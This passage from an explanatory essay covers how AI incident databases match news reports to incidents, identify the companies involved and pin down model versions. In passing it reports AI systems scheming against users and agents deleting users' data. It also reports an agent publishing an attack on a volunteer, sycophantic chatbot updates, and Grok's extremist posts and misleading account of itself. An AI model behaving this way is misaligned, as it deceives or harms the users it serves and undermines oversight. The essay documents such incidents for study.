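3. The program calculates the cosine similarity between the report's vector and each incident's. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.
4. It lists the incidents from most to least similar, and an editor chooses.

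Russo and colleagues trained the language model on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others. The model placed the right incident among its top three 98% of the time. A standard keyword search, which scores texts by the words they share, did so 58% of the time. When the model had only the titles instead of the full text, its score fell to 77%.

Exact comparisons can fail because reports of the same incident may give different figures, as one of their examples shows. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent. One headline said 54 workers were treated, and another said 24 went to hospital. A rule that required the same number of victims would separate the two articles, but their meaning is close enough for the program to group them.

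The 98% probably overstates how well the program would do in daily use. The training and test data were split by report, not by incident, so for many test reports the training data included other reports of the same incident. The AIID's editors also write incident descriptions from the reports, so if an incident has only one report, the program is matching that report with an editor's summary of it. In daily use, it would have to match a new report with a description written without that report.

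In another experiment, Russo and colleagues added the training reports in date order while keeping the test reports fixed. With the first 571 training reports, the right incident ranked in the top three 92% of the time. This figure fell to 88% with 1,713 reports but reached 95% with all 2,855, so more examples seem to help overall.

A bigger gap is that every test report belonged to an incident already on file. The program always lists candidates, even when none is right. Suppose 100 reports arrive and 40 of them belong to incidents on file. At 98%, the top three candidates would include the right incident for about 39 of those 40. For the other 60 reports, the editor would have to reject all 180 candidates. Automatically attaching each report to its first candidate would produce at least 60 false matches.

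The obvious remedy is a similarity cutoff, with a report opening a new incident if no candidate meets it. This might fail because stories about different victims can be very alike, and Russo and colleagues' results don't show how well it would work. For now, the program looks useful as a search tool for editors but unproven as a way to decide whether an incident is new.

### Building incidents from raw news

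Ranking also requires an existing list of incidents. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RiskNet*, had to build incidents directly from the news. They started with about 683 million records, mostly news articles in English and Chinese, and used keyword filters and a language model to find 777,100 reports about AI risks. Only 264,776 of these were clear enough to match, which required a main actor, a type of incident, an AI system, and either a time or a place.

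This requirement is meant to exclude composite reports, which describe many harms or a general pattern instead of a single event. It also excludes some useful reports. In a human-labelled sample, the screening recognised 76% of the reports about specific events, and the rest did not reach the matching stage.

Comparing all 264,776 reports with one another would take about 35 billion comparisons, so the program first picks candidate matches for each report. It makes two vectors per report, one from the full text and one from facts that a language model has extracted, such as the actor, the AI system, the cause and the outcome. It then finds the 150 closest reports by each vector, which gives at most 300 candidates. Using the extracted facts can match a short news item with a long feature, because they leave out most of the background that makes the two texts look different.

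This is a form of blocking, with similarity in place of an exact match on a field such as the date.

A classifier then estimates the probability that each candidate pair describes the same incident. One part checks whether seven categories agree, including the type and severity of harm, and measures the similarity of ten text fields, including the main actor and the AI system. It adds up the results with learned weights, much as Fellegi and Sunter's method adds match weights. The other part is a neural network that can detect combinations of fields. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, with three non-matching pairs for every matching one. They chose non-matching pairs that looked alike so that the classifier would learn from hard cases.

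Oddly, none of the 17 fields is a date or a place. Event descriptions may mention dates and places, but the classifier doesn't compare these directly. Two crashes involving the same car model and the same sort of injury might differ in little besides date and place.

On the test data, the classifier's precision was 0.506 and its recall 0.822. It declared 14,959 matches, of which about 7,400 were false, and missed about 1,600 true ones. Zhang and colleagues also report an accuracy of 96.3%, but this is barely better than the roughly 96.2% a program would get by never declaring a match, since fewer than 4% of the test pairs were true matches.

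The low precision is partly deliberate, because the program accepts any pair that scores at least 0.20. The next step, clustering, is meant to limit the effect of the wrong pairs.

### What happens when matches form a chain

In this example, A, B and C are three articles. A is about the Brackwell customer, and C is about the Oldmere customer. B is a magazine feature about shop chatbots that discusses both customers. The classifier links A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

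The simplest way to form clusters is to group all reports that are connected by links. If the classifier links report A to B and B to C, all three go into one incident, even if it correctly kept A and C apart. This is called chaining, or transitive merging.

One false link can cause far more wrong matches when reports are chained than when they are only paired. If A belongs to a group of 20 reports and C to another group of 20, the chain through B merges both groups. The merged group has more members, any of which could be falsely linked to another report. In a random network, a large share of the points form one connected group once the average point has more than one link. When Zhang and colleagues tried chaining, they got a single cluster of more than 260,000 reports, nearly as many as their final collection contains.

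They switched to complete linkage, which adds a report to a cluster only if it is linked to every report already there. C can't join A and B because it has no link to A. The magazine feature must still be assigned to one of the two cases, but it can no longer merge them.

Requiring a link between every pair of reports also causes more missed matches. An incident with five reports contains ten pairs, and all ten must be linked for the reports to stay together. If the classifier found each pair with a probability of 0.822, independently of the others, it would find all ten only 14% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because misses tend to involve the same few unusual reports. The test results still show a tendency to split incidents, with the program producing 476 clusters for 351 actual incidents, or 36% too many.

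Zhang and colleagues' program nevertheless scored high on their main measure of success, at 0.895 out of 1. To calculate the score, they paired each true incident with at most one of the program's clusters, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total overlap. The overlap is twice the number of shared reports, divided by the number of reports in the incident plus the number in the cluster. The score is the average overlap across all true incidents.

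This measure penalises splitting only lightly. If a program split every five-report incident into a cluster of four and a cluster of one, each incident would pair with its cluster of four, for an overlap of 8/9, or 0.889. The leftover single reports wouldn't lower the score any further. The program would get almost the same score as RiskNet while finding twice as many incidents as there were.

The program grouped the full collection of 264,776 reports into 54,386 clusters. About 30% of the clusters contain one report, and the largest contains 151. The limit of 150 candidates per vector may partly explain that maximum, though this could be a coincidence.

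Nobody knows how many of these clusters are correct. The test covered 351 incidents from curated databases, and a collection this large contains many more stories that resemble each other. Newcombe's team expected the same problem with larger marriage files.

Chaining causes trouble in small collections too. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for posts sharing evidence of AI systems secretly pursuing goals their users didn't want, or behaving in related ways. It found 895 credible posts and reduced them to 698 incidents. A program first grouped posts with similar wording into 809 clusters. It then merged clusters that mentioned the same product and the same type of action, such as "Claude" and "deleted data", if all the posts fell within 60 days and their wording was at least slightly similar. This left 690 clusters.

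The second step helped group posts that told the same story in different words, but it also chained separate incidents together. It grouped six posts about Anthropic's Claude deleting data, although each described a different user's loss. One user had lost a mobile app's directory, another a database and another a Downloads folder. The posts spanned 67 days because the 60-day limit applied to each merger, not to the resulting group.

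A review of all groups with three or more posts caught this mistake and split the group into six incidents. The review is described as manual, but Claude Opus 4.6 is listed as the software used for it. The review also found one incident that the program had divided between two groups because the accounts stressed different parts of the story. In that incident, an AI agent had published a blog post attacking a volunteer who rejected its code.

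The review seems to have wrongly split five posts about Replit, a coding service whose AI agent had deleted users' data, into five incidents. According to the authors' descriptions, two posts were about the deletion of the same production database, two were about the same wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several companies' products. That makes two incidents. The review had treated a long span of dates as a sign of separate events, but people can post about one event for months.

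### Merging databases that overlap

Databases can give each other a head start, since human editors have already grouped many of the reports. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor in order to compare AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. Their procedure mixes simple rules with a language model's judgement:

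1. They join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. For OECD entries that the other two databases don't cover, a language model removes those where no harm occurred or AI played no part in it.
3. A program forms rough clusters of records that are dated within 45 days of each other and have similar wording, with more weight on rare words.
4. The language model reads the titles, dates and summaries in each cluster and divides them into incidents.
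5. It then compares promising pairs of AIID and AIAAIC records, along with groups that the earlier steps may have wrongly separated.

The first step, matching records by shared links, needs no judgement about wording and avoids many comparisons. However, if the AIID cites the magazine feature under Brackwell and AIAAIC cites it under Oldmere, the shared link would join two different incidents.

The language model's instructions for the fourth step are much like the AIID's rules. It must group lawsuits and investigations with the original event, but keep round-ups, separate occurrences of the same kind, and similar harms by different organisations apart. In uncertain cases, it must also keep the records apart. It can't merge two AIID or AIAAIC records at this stage, so a hasty reading of a long list can't override the human editors' decisions.

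As another precaution, the fifth step rechecks any pair that the language model classifies as a match. The model classifies the pair twice more without seeing its first answer, and the step uses the majority result. It doesn't recheck pairs that the model first classifies as non-matches.

Suppose, for illustration, that the model labels 90% of true matches and 5% of non-matches as "same", and that its runs are independent. After the extra runs, it would still accept 89% of the true matches but only 0.5% of the non-matches. In reality the runs aren't independent, because a misleading summary will probably cause the same error each time, so the benefit must be smaller.

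Allmendinger and colleagues ended up with 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. They compared the language model's labels, such as the type of risk, with a human coder's on 100 incidents and found close agreement. That comparison doesn't measure how often the grouping was wrong.

### How long can a story last?

Time limits keep unrelated events apart, but coverage of an incident can continue after the limit has passed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report that the OECD monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window. Articles about the same incident that appear further apart may become separate entries. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on the monitor's incident counts, because analysis and trend stories often come out months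 or even years after the event.

Suppose the local newspaper covers the Brackwell case on 3 March and the technology site on 10 March. A trade magazine follows on 25 April, and in December a news agency reports that the customer is suing. If each article arrives as a separate record with its own date, and the wording is similar enough, the time limits alone would have these effects:

| Time limit | Articles it allows together | Incidents counted |
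|---|---|---|
| Four days (OECD monitor) | None | 4 |
| 45 days (Allmendinger and colleagues) | Newspaper and technology site | 3 |
| 60 days (Shaffer Shane and colleagues) | Newspaper, technology site and magazine | 2 |
| No limit (AIID editors) | All four | 1 |

Allmendinger and colleagues can still group a late article with an earlier record if the two share a link. Otherwise, they may count a lawsuit as a new incident, even though it belongs to the old one under their own definition. Shaffer Shane and colleagues kept 11 posts spanning 90 days in one group because all of them were about the time Claude deleted a user's home directory.

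A longer time window lets in more false candidates. At the AIID's mid-2026 rate of about 1.6 new incidents a day, a four-day window contains about six incidents that could be confused with a new report, and a 60-day window contains nearly a hundred. A long window is safe only if the program or the editor has other good evidence, such as the victim's name, the town or an unusual pair of cleaning products.

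The two databases can also make opposite errors on the same story. The OECD monitor may split it into several entries, while the AIID sometimes groups several related incidents under one title when the press has treated them as a single story. Comparing the two databases therefore requires reading the entries themselves.

### Which mistake is worse?

Allmendinger and colleagues argue for keeping doubtful records apart because a missed match leaves a duplicate, but "a wrong merge erases an incident". This is a sensible default for a program that nobody supervises closely. An editor who later finds two entries about the Brackwell customer can combine them. If the program has put the Oldmere customer in Brackwell's entry, an editor may never notice that there was a second victim.

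But a duplicate does harm beyond inflating the total, because each entry on the Brackwell case would leave out one of the two companies. A false match could put Oldmere's name on Brackwell's incident and send a regulator to the wrong company.

How cautious to be when joining two records depends on how bad a false match is compared with a missed one. If a false match is *c* times as bad, it makes sense to join the records only when the probability of a match is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This cutoff is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 90% if a false match is nine times as bad. If RiskNet's scores are accurate probabilities, its cutoff of 0.20 would, on its own, suit someone who thought a missed match was four times as bad as a false one. But RiskNet also uses complete linkage, which strongly favours keeping records apart, so the combined system doesn't correspond to any simple view of how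 bad the two errors are.

An editor doesn't always have to decide whether two reports describe the same incident. Fellegi and Sunter allowed a "possible link" for doubtful pairs, and Atherton and McGregor's instruction to seek a review when the boundary is unclear has much the same purpose. RiskNet puts every report in exactly one cluster, so a user can't see which decisions were close. If it also published the pairs that narrowly failed to match, with their scores, an engineer at Corvane could review every case that might involve Tern, and a researcher counting victims could use only the firm matches.

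## How well do databases identify the companies involved?

Once an editor has joined the two Brackwell articles, the incident has a deployer, Brackwell, and a developer, Corvane. But in many incidents, no article names the company that built the system. When an article does name a company, it may use a brand name, a former name or the name of a subsidiary, and someone still has to decide what role the company played.

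### Fields for companies and systems

Both the AIID and AIAAIC have fields for the developer and the deployer, but when Agarwal and Nene compared them in May 2024, only AIAAIC had a column for the system's name. The AIID has since added an "implicated systems" field. The comparison left out the OECD monitor, which was still under development. Readers can identify the companies behind an OECD entry from the news articles it links to, as Allmendinger and colleagues did with a language model.

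People who submit a report to the AIID supply its web address, title, author, dates and text. An editor then adds the companies, choosing names from a shared list or entering new ones. Atherton and McGregor don't require a name in any of the company fields. For new incidents, they want both the specific system and a general class, such as "chatbots", when the evidence supports them. Editors who correct an older record for another reason don't have to research a missing system name, so an empty system field in an old record doesn't mean that the news articles didn't name the system.

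All the fields draw on a shared list, which includes products, people and groups as well as companies. This makes it easy to enter ChatGPT as the developer instead of OpenAI. Atherton and McGregor say that products entered in company fields are among the old errors editors should fix first.

### Counting the unknowns

For years, AI Incident Database editors who didn't know a name could enter a placeholder. The database has pages for *Unknown AI developers*, for both *Unknown large language model developer* and *Unknown large language model developers*, and for *Unknown generative AI tools*, which replaces a missing system name. Incident 977, about an AI-driven news platform, has its own placeholder, "Unknown AI news platform developer".

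Missing names are hard to count because there are so many placeholders. Agarwal and Nene found that "unknown" was the fourth most common deployer in the AIID, with 23 incidents, behind Tesla, Facebook and Google. That count includes only the plain label "unknown". Richards and colleagues also found labels such as "unknown-hacker", which they recoded as unknown before counting.

Atherton and McGregor now discourage these placeholders. They advise editors to enter a role instead, such as "scammers" or "chatbot developers", if the sources support one, and otherwise to leave the name out. The new labels are more informative, but a program that counts every label without the word "unknown" as an identified company would show identification improving even if editors had identified no more companies.

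The guide also forbids guessing. An editor may not enter OpenAI as the developer just because its models are popular or an image resembles its products' style. This rule prevents false matches but causes more missed ones.

How many names are missing depends on what one counts. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tried to match AIID incidents to companies listed on US stock markets. They used a copy of the database from 27 July 2026, with 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026:

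| Result | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to a US-listed company | 307 | 22% |
| Private company | 243 | 17% |
| Foreign-listed or delisted company | 41 | 3% |
| Organisation they couldn't place with enough confidence | 400 | 29% |
| Only generic or individual actors, not an identifiable firm | 398 | 29% |

They could therefore identify a specific company in 591 incidents, or 43%. The records for the 400 doubtful cases include an organisation's name, but an outsider cannot always tell which company the name belongs to.

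Company names are missing mostly from incidents of deliberate misuse, such as scams and deepfakes, because victims see the fake video but not the software that made it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 1,706 of 3,828 misuse incidents (45%) had no company or other responsible organisation named. Richards and colleagues found that incidents with neither a known developer nor a known deployer mostly involved deepfakes. Incidents with named companies are therefore not a random sample of all incidents.

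### What is OpenAI's 14% a share of?

An older page of the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses AIID data, lists the developer as unknown for almost half of incidents. On that page, OpenAI and Meta have the most incidents of any company, with 14% and 10% of the incidents since 2015 whose developer was one of the ten most frequently reported.

Even so, the numbers are odd. If all ten developers are companies, their shares must add up to at least 100%. OpenAI and Meta together have 24%, so the other eight would need to average at least 9.5% each, yet none can have more than Meta's 10%. It is very unlikely that eight companies would be so nearly tied. The figures make more sense if "unknown" is counted as one of the ten "developers" and makes up a large part of the total.

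Suppose there are 1,000 incidents: 480 with an unknown developer, 320 with one of nine leading companies and 200 with some other developer. If "unknown" is one of the ten, OpenAI's 14% is 112 of 800 incidents. Those 112 are also 11% of all incidents, 22% of those with a known developer and 35% of those involving the nine leading companies. A reader who sees only "OpenAI, 14%" therefore can't tell what share of all incidents is attributed to OpenAI.

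### One company under several names

Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to merge a subsidiary with its parent or a product with its maker. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, should therefore be listed separately from its parent, Alphabet, which also owns Google. This keeps the records precise, but anyone who wants totals for whole corporate groups has to add the links between companies.

Chincholikar and Chawla used a list to match names in the AI Incident Database to publicly traded companies. Of their 307 incidents, they linked 47 to a company only through a subsidiary, product or platform. Waymo accounted for 17 of these and Cruise, the driverless-car company owned by General Motors, for 12. General Motors had 14 incidents, and might have had as few as two if subsidiaries had not been linked to their parent companies.

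Counting brands and subsidiaries with their owners can also change which company has the most incidents. OpenAI and Meta lead on the MIT page, but Allmendinger and colleagues, who grouped companies this way, found more incidents for Alphabet than for OpenAI. They also used more databases, so the grouping may not fully explain the difference.

A change of name is fairly simple to handle, since the company stays the same and the old name becomes an alias. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, but Agarwal and Nene's 2024 list of deployers still had 36 incidents under "facebook". That label could mean either the company before 2021 or the social network, which kept its name.

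Ownership records need to date each change of owner so that incidents can be linked to whoever owned the business at the time. Chincholikar and Chawla checked this for the 47 incidents they had linked through a subsidiary, product or platform. The link was correct in 44 cases, and two more involved in-house products, not acquisitions. The last, Incident 501, concerned naviHealth before UnitedHealth Group bought it, so a list of current owners would have attributed it to the wrong company. The study also wrongly excluded an incident that involved Twitter while it was still publicly listed, because it excluded all companies that had since delisted.

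The right company to link to an incident can depend on why someone is asking. Suppose a larger company, Halden, buys Corvane in June. Halden had nothing to do with Tern in March, so linking the shower-drain incident to Halden's safety record would be a false match. But a regulator who wants somebody to fix Tern in July should call Halden. A database can serve both purposes if it records Corvane as the developer and keeps a separate, dated list of owners.

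### When several companies are involved

Chincholikar and Chawla assigned each incident to a single company, although 27 of the 307 had at least two listed candidates, and one had five. They used a fixed order of preference to choose between candidates. To test the matching, a second person independently chose the company for 80 incidents and agreed with the original choice on 82.5% of them.

The two coders disagreed only on incidents with several candidate companies. The 80 incidents included all 27 of these. The coders agreed on 13 of the 27 and on all 53 of the others. When the researchers reviewed the 14 disagreements, they kept the original company in ten and accepted the second coder's choice in four.

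Much of this disagreement comes from having to choose one company. If a database can list both, as the AIID does, coders don't have to decide which matters more, but they still have to decide whether each should be listed. In 14 of the 307 incidents, the listed company had only hosted someone else's content or activity. In another eight, it had no evident role as developer, deployer or host, and in some of these it was the party harmed.

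### Similar names

AIID editors sort out names by hand while reading the news articles. In a student project at George Washington University, Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun (*Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation*, 2025) tried to automate part of this work. They used a small language model to turn each name already in the database into a vector, as Russo and colleagues' program does with reports.

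They then sorted the vectors into 100 groups using k-means. This method starts with 100 centre points, assigns each name to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average position of its names. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The students labelled the groups by hand and used them in a diagram that connected developers with deployers and alleged victims. They didn't measure how often the groups were right, and they wrote that the method needed better tuning for incident data.

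Groups like these can help to find names of the same kind, such as hospitals or police forces, but they can't show which names belong to the same company. The students chose 100 groups in advance, and k-means puts every name into one of them, even a name unrelated to the others. Since the AIID has far more than 100 names, many different organisations must share a group.

Similar spelling doesn't reliably show whether two names refer to the same organization. "Brackwell" and "Ask Brackwell" look alike, but one is a company and the other is its product. Two countries can each have a Ministry of Education. "Facebook" and "Meta" look nothing alike but can mean the same company.

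The AIID has a tool that suggests pairs of entries with similar names, and editors decide whether to merge them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors never to merge entries based on the similarity score alone. When an editor merges two entries, the software deletes one and replaces it with the other in every incident that used it. Editors can't undo this through the ordinary interface. A false match between two company names can change dozens of incidents, compared with the one or two damaged by a false match between reports.

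### Why deployers are harder than developers

Allmendinger and colleagues identified the companies from scratch, because the databases define companies' roles differently from the EU law the researchers wanted to follow. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each incident's record and the articles cited in it. The model had to support each identification with a quotation and answer "unknown" if no passage supported one. It also separated organisations that the sources name from those they only describe, such as "a US regional bank", a distinction that would be lost if the field were left empty.

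A smaller Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The researchers measured the agreement between the two models with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two coders will sometimes agree by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chincholikar and Chawla's two coders, for example, agreed on 82.5% of the incidents and had a kappa of 0.79, which implies that they would have agreed on about 17% by chance.

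In three runs, kappa was between 0.86 and 0.92 for providers, the EU's term for developers, but between 0.66 and 0.84 for deployers. The deployer result depended heavily on the run, which is a reason for caution.

A high kappa shows only that the models agreed with each other, and two models from the same company can misread an article in the same way. The researchers also compared Opus with a human coder on 100 incidents and found a kappa of 0.92. That figure pools all the labels, including the type of risk and who suffered the harm, so it doesn't show how often the company labels were correct.

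A system's developer usually stays the same from one incident to the next, but its deployer depends on what happened in each case. In April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's support chatbot to reset the passwords of Instagram accounts. The AIID lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers, which fits its current definition, covering anyone who intentionally used the system. An earlier AIID definition, quoted by Richards and colleagues, covered only those responsible for the system in the real world. Under EU law, a deployer uses a system "under its authority", so Allmendinger and colleagues named only Meta.

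Some of their other decisions may surprise anyone who expects the deployer to be a company that runs a product:

| Incident | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers take over Instagram accounts through Meta's chatbot | Meta | Meta |
| Google's Gemini sends a threatening message to a student | Google | None, because the student used it privately |
| Researchers find that speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers | Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft | The researchers who tested it |
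| A robot punctures a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse | Unknown | Amazon |

Coders follow written rules to identify the deployer. A journalist or researcher who tests a product already on the market counts as its deployer. So does someone who makes a deepfake to run a scam for money, but not someone who makes one for personal revenge. A coder who reads an article correctly can still choose the wrong deployer by applying the wrong rule.

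Identifying the provider isn't always simple either. Under EU law, this depends on who puts a system into service under their own name, so Brackwell would probably be both the provider and the deployer of Ask Brackwell, and Corvane would be an "upstream provider" that supplied a component. An AIID editor would enter Corvane as a developer. Both records could be correct, but a program that treated "provider" and "developer" as the same field would report a conflict.

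Allmendinger and colleagues left upstream providers out of their main analysis, which compared incidents with companies' filings. Including them added 53 incidents to the 1,901 already matched, most of them linked to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. This small increase may understate upstream providers' involvement, because an article about a shop's chatbot may not name the company that supplied the model.

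### Do companies name the incidents themselves?

A company can often find out which of its systems was involved, so its own statements could fill some of these gaps. Companies listed in the United States file regular reports with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Chincholikar and Chawla searched the main types of these reports for the 12 months after each of their 307 incidents.

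Company filings described only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in enough detail to recognise the event. For three more, the company reported a lawsuit or investigation that followed but did not clearly describe the incident. In 278 cases the filings contained only general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and in the remaining 22 they did not contain even that. The few incidents that appeared were often expensive. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise.

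Because keyword searches can miss oddly worded passages, the researchers read all the relevant filings for 40 of the incidents without a clear mention, and found nothing the searches had missed. The three legal cases are less certain because a second coder categorized each one differently from the first. At worst, this disagreement lowers the number of incidents with any specific disclosure from seven to five.

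Allmendinger and colleagues got a similar result from a larger collection, in which companies had reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) themselves. Neither study covers companies without SEC filings. OpenAI had no filings in the larger collection, but it was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

These low numbers don't show that companies broke the law. SEC rules concern what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one misleading chatbot answer is unlikely to matter to the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. But because so few filings mention an incident, researchers can rarely use filings to check whether a database has named the right company.

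Errors in matching companies had almost no effect on Chincholikar and Chawla's main result. The share of incidents without specific disclosure was 97.7%, and 97.6% after they removed the 14 incidents that the two coders had matched to different companies. Almost no company had reported its incidents, so matching an incident to the wrong company rarely changed whether it counted as disclosed. A count of incidents for each company would be much more sensitive to these errors. McDonald's had four incidents in the sample, so if two were matched to it by mistake, its count would be double the true number.

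## How can the exact model, version and configuration be identified?

Even if an editor has recorded both Brackwell and Corvane, someone who wants to prevent a repeat still needs to know which version of Tern answered the customer on 2 March and what instructions it had been given. Looking up which version was current that day often fails, because companies change the model behind a name, and one name can cover several models at once.

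### One name, several models

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name. It withdrew one of them in April 2025 because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to reconstruct what the name covered:

| Date in 2025 | What "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT was |
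|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The earlier version, except for a small number of users in a trial of the new one |
| 24–25 April | Either version, depending on whether the update had reached the user |
| 26 April to late on 27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| 28 April and about 24 hours after | Either version, while OpenAI restored the earlier one |

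In less than a week, the same model name referred to two sets of weights and at least two system prompts. OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance, and it later admitted that it had given too little information about the changes in its release notes. An editor who checked the notes at the time would have had little reason to record a new version.

Software can also choose a model separately for each question. Corvane could send easy questions to a small Tern model and hard ones to a large one, without the customer or Brackwell seeing the choice. Requests also sometimes go to the wrong servers by mistake. In August 2025, a fault at Anthropic sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

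Fine-tuned copies, which have had extra training for a particular purpose, can also be hard to identify. If Brackwell paid for a copy of Tern fine-tuned on its product manuals, Corvane's public release notes probably wouldn't list it.

An AI agent, which carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser, may use more than one model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that a system can contain, for example, one model that writes responses and another that checks them. If Ask Brackwell worked this way, one model would have written the dangerous advice and the other would have let it through.

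### What the user can show

The customer's account is the weakest evidence. Customers can name the product and the day, and they may have a screenshot. But screenshots are easy to edit, and a genuine one may show only the name of a product or model family.

A chatbot's answer about which model it is isn't conclusive, because it is generated text like any other. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in posts on X. PolitiFact (2025) quotes a later post in which Grok blamed "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". A few days after the episode, xAI instead blamed a set of instructions.

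If a user submits a conversation ID with a complaint, OpenAI can use it to find the logs of that conversation, according to Ezell and colleagues. Outsiders can't verify anything from the ID alone.

### Release dates and the odds of each version

Release dates can narrow the candidates to two versions. Choosing between them requires knowing how much each was in use and how often each shows the behaviour.

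Suppose that on the day of the accident Corvane was running two versions of Tern side by side, with version A handling 30% of the traffic and version B 70%. Suppose also that A gives dangerous advice in four of every 1,000 conversations about drains, and B in one of every 1,000. In 10,000 such conversations, A would handle 3,000 and give 12 dangerous answers, while B would handle 7,000 and give seven. The probability that A gave the customer's dangerous answer is therefore 12 out of 19, or 63%.

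Record linkage uses the same arithmetic. The traffic gives starting odds of 3 to 7 for A against B, and the fourfold difference in behaviour raises them to 12 to 7. Traffic alone would have given B a probability of 70%. If A showed the behaviour only twice as often as B, the probability for A would be 46%, and if it did so ten times as often, 81%.

"Responsible" here means only that A wrote the answer. The customer might have received the same advice from B. If B had handled all 10,000 conversations, there would have been ten dangerous answers instead of 19, so only nine of the 19 (47%) are extra errors from using A.

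The traffic share must also match the time of the incident and the product used. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its serving faults, reports that the routing fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. If a misrouted request were four times as likely as a correctly routed one to produce a given bad answer, the probability that the answer came from a misrouted request would be about 3% at the start and 43% in the worst hour. For customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's service, where the fault peaked at 0.18% of requests, that probability would never have exceeded 1%.

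Outsiders can estimate how often each of the two versions misbehaves if both are still available to test, but they usually need the company to tell them what share of traffic each version received.

### The company's explanation

A company can see its own code and logs, so its explanation deserves more weight than a release date. But the company has a reputation to protect, and its first explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

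The explanations for Grok's behaviour changed within days. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) quoted Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI, who attributed a rightward shift in Grok's answers to a new system prompt. The next day, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI gave a detailed account late on 11 July, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The company said that an update to code that feeds the chatbot had brought back a set of outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and that these stayed in use for 16 hours.

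xAI's engineers found the harmful lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. One line described the chatbot as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of a post and to keep the reply engaging, which led it to repeat the extremism of the users it was answering.

The 16 hours would have ended at 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, about when Grok's account disowned the earlier posts, according to PolitiFact. This timing is consistent with the explanation, but it can't confirm which lines caused the posts.

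Anthropic's list of affected models grew as its engineers investigated. On 9 September, the company's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed faults in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. Three days later, the company added Opus 3. The full report on 17 September described three faults, one of which had also affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. An editor who relied on the first notice would have left out three models, so a database should record the date of the notice or report it used.

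### Asking the same question again

An investigator can also ask the chatbot the customer's question repeatedly and count how often it gives the dangerous answer. Changing one setting and repeating the test can help locate the cause.

The New York Times tested Grok with the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Its reporters put 41 political questions to the model through its API. With the 11 July prompt, the answers were further right than before on more than half of the questions. A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers, which suggests that the prompts caused the shift.

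However, this was a reconstruction, because the reporters could restore old prompts but not necessarily the model weights or surrounding code from that time. xAI said the instructions behind the Hitler posts came from a change to that code, so testing only the official system prompts might not have revealed the cause.

Testing for a rare fault requires many attempts. If Tern gives the dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts won't produce it. It would take about 3,000 attempts without a dangerous answer to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

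Even a fault that affects many people can be hard to reproduce. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes a bug in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The tool was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later step, which made Claude seem forgetful. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displays reasoning hid the bug in most of its tests. One of the 2025 faults could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

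### Fingerprinting a model from its answers

An investigator learns little from repeat testing if the model being tested is mislabeled. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) notes that a customer who requests a model by name receives only text, which doesn't prove that the named model wrote it. A provider could save money by substituting an older or cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines this risk among companies that resell access to other companies' models.

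Model fingerprinting tries to identify a model from its answers alone. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) used one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet". Models often give the same popular answers, but each also tends to repeat some unusual ones.

Suppose model X answered "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in six of eight trials, and model Y never did. Parikh adds 0.1 to each count, so that one unexpected answer can't rule a model out completely. The formula for the estimated probability of an answer is:

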